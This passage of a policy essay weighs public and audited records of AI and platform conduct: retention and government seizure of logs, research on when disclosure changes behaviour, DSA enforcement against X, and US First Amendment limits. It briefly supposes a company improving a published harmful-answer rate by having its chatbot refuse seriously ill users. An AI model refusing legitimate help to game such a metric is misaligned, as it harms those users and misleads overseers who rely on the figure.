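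Anthropic is probably right that the attack would rarely be worth the effort. But the Imperial team worked from finished results, so it couldn't test the effect of planted conversations. The same defences also hinder auditors. If an auditor created 50 dangerous conversations to test whether Anthropic's system detects them, most would never reach the sample, and the rest would be too few to form a group. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare cases.

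### What if a government wants the logs?

Civil liberties advocates can object to keeping records for oversight at all. Someone might ask a chatbot about organising a protest or getting an abortion, and a later government might make either a crime. Secure environments and confidentiality agreements restrict auditors, but they don't stop police with a court order. A log of what an agent bought, read and sent for someone could be even more revealing than that person's search history.

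Oversight adds less to this danger if the company would have kept the records anyway. Companies already store many conversations to detect misuse, so an auditor who only samples those adds fairly little risk. A law that made companies keep chats they now delete would create a new target.

Deleting records quickly is the most reliable protection, because nobody can seize deleted records, but it also destroys evidence. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false tip 81 days after they received it. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had no record of the tip by then. One compromise is to delete conversations early but keep a short record of what an agent did to other people's systems, such as the form it sent and when. Another is to preserve the relevant logs as soon as someone reports harm or a researcher applies for access. A court can also order a company to stop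 deleting, so a short limit protects records only if the law lets the company keep to it.

Keeping a random sample protects most people if the company samples accounts rather than conversations. If it keeps 1% of all conversations, a user with 500 conversations has a 99% chance of having at least one in the archive (1 − 0.99^500). If it keeps everything from 1% of accounts, 99% of users aren't in the archive at all. Either way the sample will contain few serious cases, so the company would also have to keep the conversations that its filters flag, which are the ones a hostile government would ask for first.

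The law can also limit what anyone may do with the records, as the DSA does for data that regulators demand. Such a rule gives a court grounds to refuse requests from a tax office or an immigration service, but a government that wants the data may be able to change the rule.

Splitting up the records makes it harder to seize them all at once. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system, due to start rolling out in autumn 2026, that keeps the data for detecting misuse in cloud storage controlled by each business customer. A government that wanted all the data would have to approach every customer, and so would an auditor. If a customer's own staff were misusing the model, the auditor would also have to request the evidence from the customer under investigation.

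## Who can compel disclosure, and does it change what companies do?

Opening records to auditors costs money and exposes some private information even when everyone is careful, so it is justified only if it brings some benefit. Evidence from other industries suggests that disclosure can improve companies' conduct, but mostly when the people who see the information have some power over the company.

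Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, used eight American disclosure systems to work out when publishing information changes behaviour. They describe a chain of events, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A law makes a company publish information.
2. Customers, investors or neighbours notice the information and understand it.
3. They act on it, for example by buying from a competitor.
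4. The company notices and works out why.
5. It decides that changing is worth the cost.

Disclosure can fail to change behavior at any step. Workers who learn that their factory uses hazardous chemicals may have no other job to go to. A carmaker that loses sales over its safety ratings may need three or four years to design a safer car.

Disclosure can also change people's behaviour without achieving what the law intended. If shoppers use nutrition labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what they buy without reducing their risk of heart disease.

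Disclosed information has to fit the way people already make decisions. Customers see a restaurant's hygiene grade at the door, but few patients check a hospital's error record before an operation. Fung, Graham and Weil examined 18 transparency policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

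Ad libraries such as Meta's are consulted mainly by journalists, researchers and regulators. Hardly anyone checks Meta's library before deciding whether to use Instagram, so Meta is unlikely to lose users over what the library contains. The library will change Meta's conduct only if Meta cares how those other groups respond.

### Restaurant grades, workplace safety and heart surgery

Fung and colleagues used the restaurant grading system that Los Angeles County introduced in January 1998 as their model of successful disclosure. A 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared.

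The 20% figure doesn't seem to hold up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected 26 years of hospital data, compared with five years in the original study, for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions were already falling from a peak. They also found the same "benefit" when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

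Jin and Leslie replied, and Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered them. The new study didn't re-examine the other findings, that restaurants' inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to the grades. The grades may therefore have changed behavior without reducing illness.

Workplace safety is a better example of disclosure working. In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could estimate the effect of the publicity itself.

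After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. But the improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions, probably because workers elsewhere could read the same news but had little leverage over their employers. OSHA's own inspectors supplied the facts, so employers could not leave anything out.

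In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards with the death rates of heart bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon, and the policy backfired badly. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew things about their patients that no adjustment captured, so they could improve their scores by turning away the riskiest cases.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, who got more operations but no clear health benefit. Among sicker heart attack patients, readmissions with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The study covers only the first few years, and the long-run effects may have been better.

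Earlier studies had called the report cards a success because fewer bypass patients were dying. Those studies counted only people who had the operation, so they missed the patients surgeons had refused. Similarly, an AI company that had to publish the share of its chatbot's medical answers that were harmful could improve the figure by making the chatbot refuse to answer seriously ill people. If the published record left out refusals, readers would see only the improvement.

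### What have platform records changed?

The table lists some cases in which outsiders or auditors reported a problem with a platform.

| Finding | What followed |
|---|---|
| X's ad repository lacked many ads, and its API didn't work | A fine in December 2025 and a repair plan in July 2026 |
| TikTok's ad repository left out content, payers and targeting | Binding promises in December 2025, none of them in place the following April |
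| Snapchat's ad repository was almost always unavailable | Snap addressed the cause after AI Forensics reported it |
| Meta's apps didn't offer a proper choice of a feed without profiling | A Dutch court ordered a new interface, which Meta introduced in the Netherlands |
| Pornhub failed its audit on protecting minors two years running | Pornhub still refuses site-wide age verification |

Outsiders' evidence became much more useful once a regulator could use it to impose a fine. X knew from November 2023 that its API was broken and left it that way for more than a year. Snap acted without a penalty, but it only had to fix a technical fault.

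In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) points out that most of the European Commission's evidence against X was reproducible, so researchers without confidential documents could in principle have reached the same conclusions. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom needed even less access for its Dutch case against Meta, because every user could see the interface. At the first hearing, Meta gave no technical explanation or justification for its design.

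Even when a company is fined, it may only promise to change. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects that X offered its repair plan to avoid daily penalties and could lose interest if it wins in court. He notes that no researcher in one public tracker of applications for X's data had got direct access. Researchers can test the plan by applying again and comparing the results.

These cases can't show how often disclosure works, because there is no comparison group like Johnson's and successes get more attention than failures. But they suggest that when a problem is on record and no one can enforce a change, companies will mostly fix it only if they don't mind doing so.

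### Seeing a system without being able to change it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) makes a more general argument against relying on transparency. It argues that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without being able to govern it, although they often assume that each step leads to the next.

Exposure works through shame, so it has little effect on a company that shame can't hurt. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have kept operating despite years of calls for openness. If bad conduct continues after everyone has seen it, the public may become more cynical. A company can also comply by publishing so much that nobody finds the important part. X's bloated file of paid posts had much the same effect, whether or not X intended it.

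Ananny and Crawford also object to examining only the software. No one can tell from a model's code, for example, whether the staff who use it have time to check its output. They recommend examining the whole system of people and software.

In the best reply, *Towards platform observability*, Rieder and Hofmann (2020) accept most of this criticism. They agree that opening the "black box" once would achieve little, partly because users' behaviour keeps changing what the algorithms do. They propose "observability", a lasting ability to study what platforms do and how they affect society, backed by a legal framework. They intend this as a tool of regulation, not a substitute for it.

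They also explain that doing without records would be worse, because companies refuse to provide the data for independent studies and then cite the lack of such studies as evidence that they do no harm. The X case supports this strong answer, since the Commission proved its claims about ads without having to understand X's recommendation algorithm. But observability still needs an audience with the skills and authority to use it. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, are cautiously hopeful that the DSA's database of moderation decisions will widen that audience, despite its flaws.

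### What can a US law require?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A court can therefore block a law that requires a public record before anyone has used the record.

Maryland tried to compel disclosure in 2018 with a law requiring online publishers of political ads to post the buyer's identity, the amount paid and the names of anyone who controlled the buyer. Publishers had to keep the information for a year after the election, according to *Maryland Disclosure Requirements for Online Political Ads Violates the First Amendment* (2019), on Eric Goldman's law blog. The Washington Post and other newspapers sued.

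In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Maryland from enforcing these duties against the newspapers. According to Justia's summary, *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the court accepted that the state had important aims but found its method too indirect and burdensome. The law singled out political speech and forced newspapers to carry particular messages on their own websites.

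*Breaking news the sky is falling* (2020), on the Maryland Appellate Blog, criticises the ruling and notes that none of the plaintiffs or their supporters wanted to buy online political ads. That weakens any claim about advertisers' speech, but newspapers have their own rights over what they publish. The case left open whether Maryland could impose the same duties on a company like Facebook. The law firm Wiley's *Washington Post Wins Legal Challenge Against Maryland’s Political Disclosure Law* (2020) warned that the Honest Ads Act, a bill then before Congress, contained almost identical duties.

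California's AB 587 required social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court ruled in September 2024 that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

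Courts are more lenient toward laws that require companies to disclose plain facts. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Judges disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising.

In the US, an AI record would be safest from legal challenge if it kept to such facts. A model's version and launch date should qualify, and the number of accounts a company banned for distributing malware might too. A duty to report how often a chatbot spread "misinformation" would invite the same challenge that AB 587 faced, since people disagree about what the word covers.

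Even laws that require only factual disclosures will face lawsuits. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI argued that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A law requiring a narrower record could survive the speech claim but still fail on the trade-secret claim.

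Congress could also let officials see a company's records without making them public. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to give the department material such as code and training data on request. The bill doesn't set up a public record or give independent researchers access, so researchers would learn only what officials chose to release.

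### American pressure on the DSA

US officials have opposed the EU's approach. The day before the Commission fined X, Vice President JD Vance accused Brussels of "attacking American companies over garbage". The US commerce secretary had already said that the EU must change its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium (Jahangir, 2025, *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M*).

Some of the pressure falls on individuals. That same week, the US government announced closer checks on applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas, looking for past work such as content moderation or fact-checking, which it regards as censorship. Later in December, it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and on four leaders of European groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. A young researcher who hopes to work in the US now has a reason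 to avoid studying these topics, even if the DSA allows the research.

Free speech critics of the DSA argue that a company that risks a large fine will delete lawful posts to be safe. If it applies the same rules everywhere, Americans will lose posts because of a European law. This worry is reasonable when it concerns duties to act against illegal content, and even more reasonable when it concerns duties to address vaguer risks to "civic discourse".

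This objection is weak against the X decision, which didn't require X to remove anyone's posts. It would be stronger against another investigation of X that the Commission had open at the time, one of several, which concerned illegal content.

The Commission answers that making laws to protect its citizens is the EU's "sovereign right", and that it enforces them objectively and transparently (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Its digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that companies that comply aren't fined. The transparency claim is the weakest part of this answer. Fabbri notes that the Commission presumes the evidence in its DSA investigations to be confidential, and it took months to publish the X decision itself.

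In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join X's and Musk's challenges to the fine at the EU's General Court. The grounds in the department's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) mainly concern jurisdiction and company law. The Commission had used a concept from competition law to treat X, its parent companies and Musk as a single economic unit, and made them jointly liable. The department objects that the law generally protects shareholders from a company's liabilities, and that the Commission drew in American businesses unconnected with X.

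If the court agreed only with that argument, Musk might escape liability while researchers kept their rights. A ruling that narrowed Article 40 would matter far more, because it would affect researchers' access to every very large service. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to join the case so that the judges hear from researchers.

The Commission is also under pressure to act faster. Before the fine, French President Emmanuel Macron complained that it was enforcing the DSA too slowly.

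### Who should run a record of AI?

A record has to survive this kind of politics, as well as the company's changes of mind. The main options compare roughly as follows.

| Who runs it | Cost | Independence | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Lowest, since it already holds the data | Weak, because it decides what goes in | Good only if a law requires the record |
| A regulator | Higher, with staff and systems to pay for | Independent of the company but not of the government | Good until a new government changes the rules |
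| An independent body | Similar to a regulator, but without a guaranteed budget | Strongest, if neither funders nor companies control it | Weak without secure funding and a legal right to data |

A company can easily withdraw a voluntary record, as Meta did when it closed CrowdTangle. A legal duty helps but doesn't guarantee a good record. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) describes a growing mismatch between the access that the DSA requires and what platforms' APIs provide.

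Regulators can force companies to file disclosures, and the DSA's database shows that a public body can handle millions of entries a day. But governments also weaken their own records, as the US did with its inventories of federal AI and its crash reports for automated cars.

An independent body without legal powers depends on what others choose to share. Social Science One could choose its own researchers but still got incomplete data from Facebook. The AI Incident Database doesn't need companies' permission, but it relies largely on news coverage.

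Disclosure also tends to lack organised defenders because its benefits are spread thinly over many people, as Fung, Graham and colleagues (2003) observe in an earlier paper on what makes disclosure last. The companies that must disclose are few, and they may see the record as a threat to their reputation or market. Researchers have begun to organise through groups like the Coalition, but they have far less money than the companies.

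Funding shouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which raised its food safety budget by about 19%, and inspecting a kitchen is much simpler than auditing an AI company. Under the DSA, very large services already pay an annual fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. A similar levy could pay for an AI record, but it should be based on revenue or usage, because with a cap based on net income, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many people use its chatbot.

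The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. The company would keep the detailed logs, because nobody else can record what happens on its servers. A regulator would set the format, hold the public entries and punish companies that don't file. A separate body would draw the samples and check them, with funding from the levy and a legal right to the data. Universities or archives in several countries should also keep copies of the public entries, which would cost little and stop any single government from erasing the history.

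This would cost more than leaving everything to the company, and the three organisations can blame each other when something goes missing. But a company would have to hide a failure from both the regulator and the checkers, and ending the checks would require a government to change the law openly.
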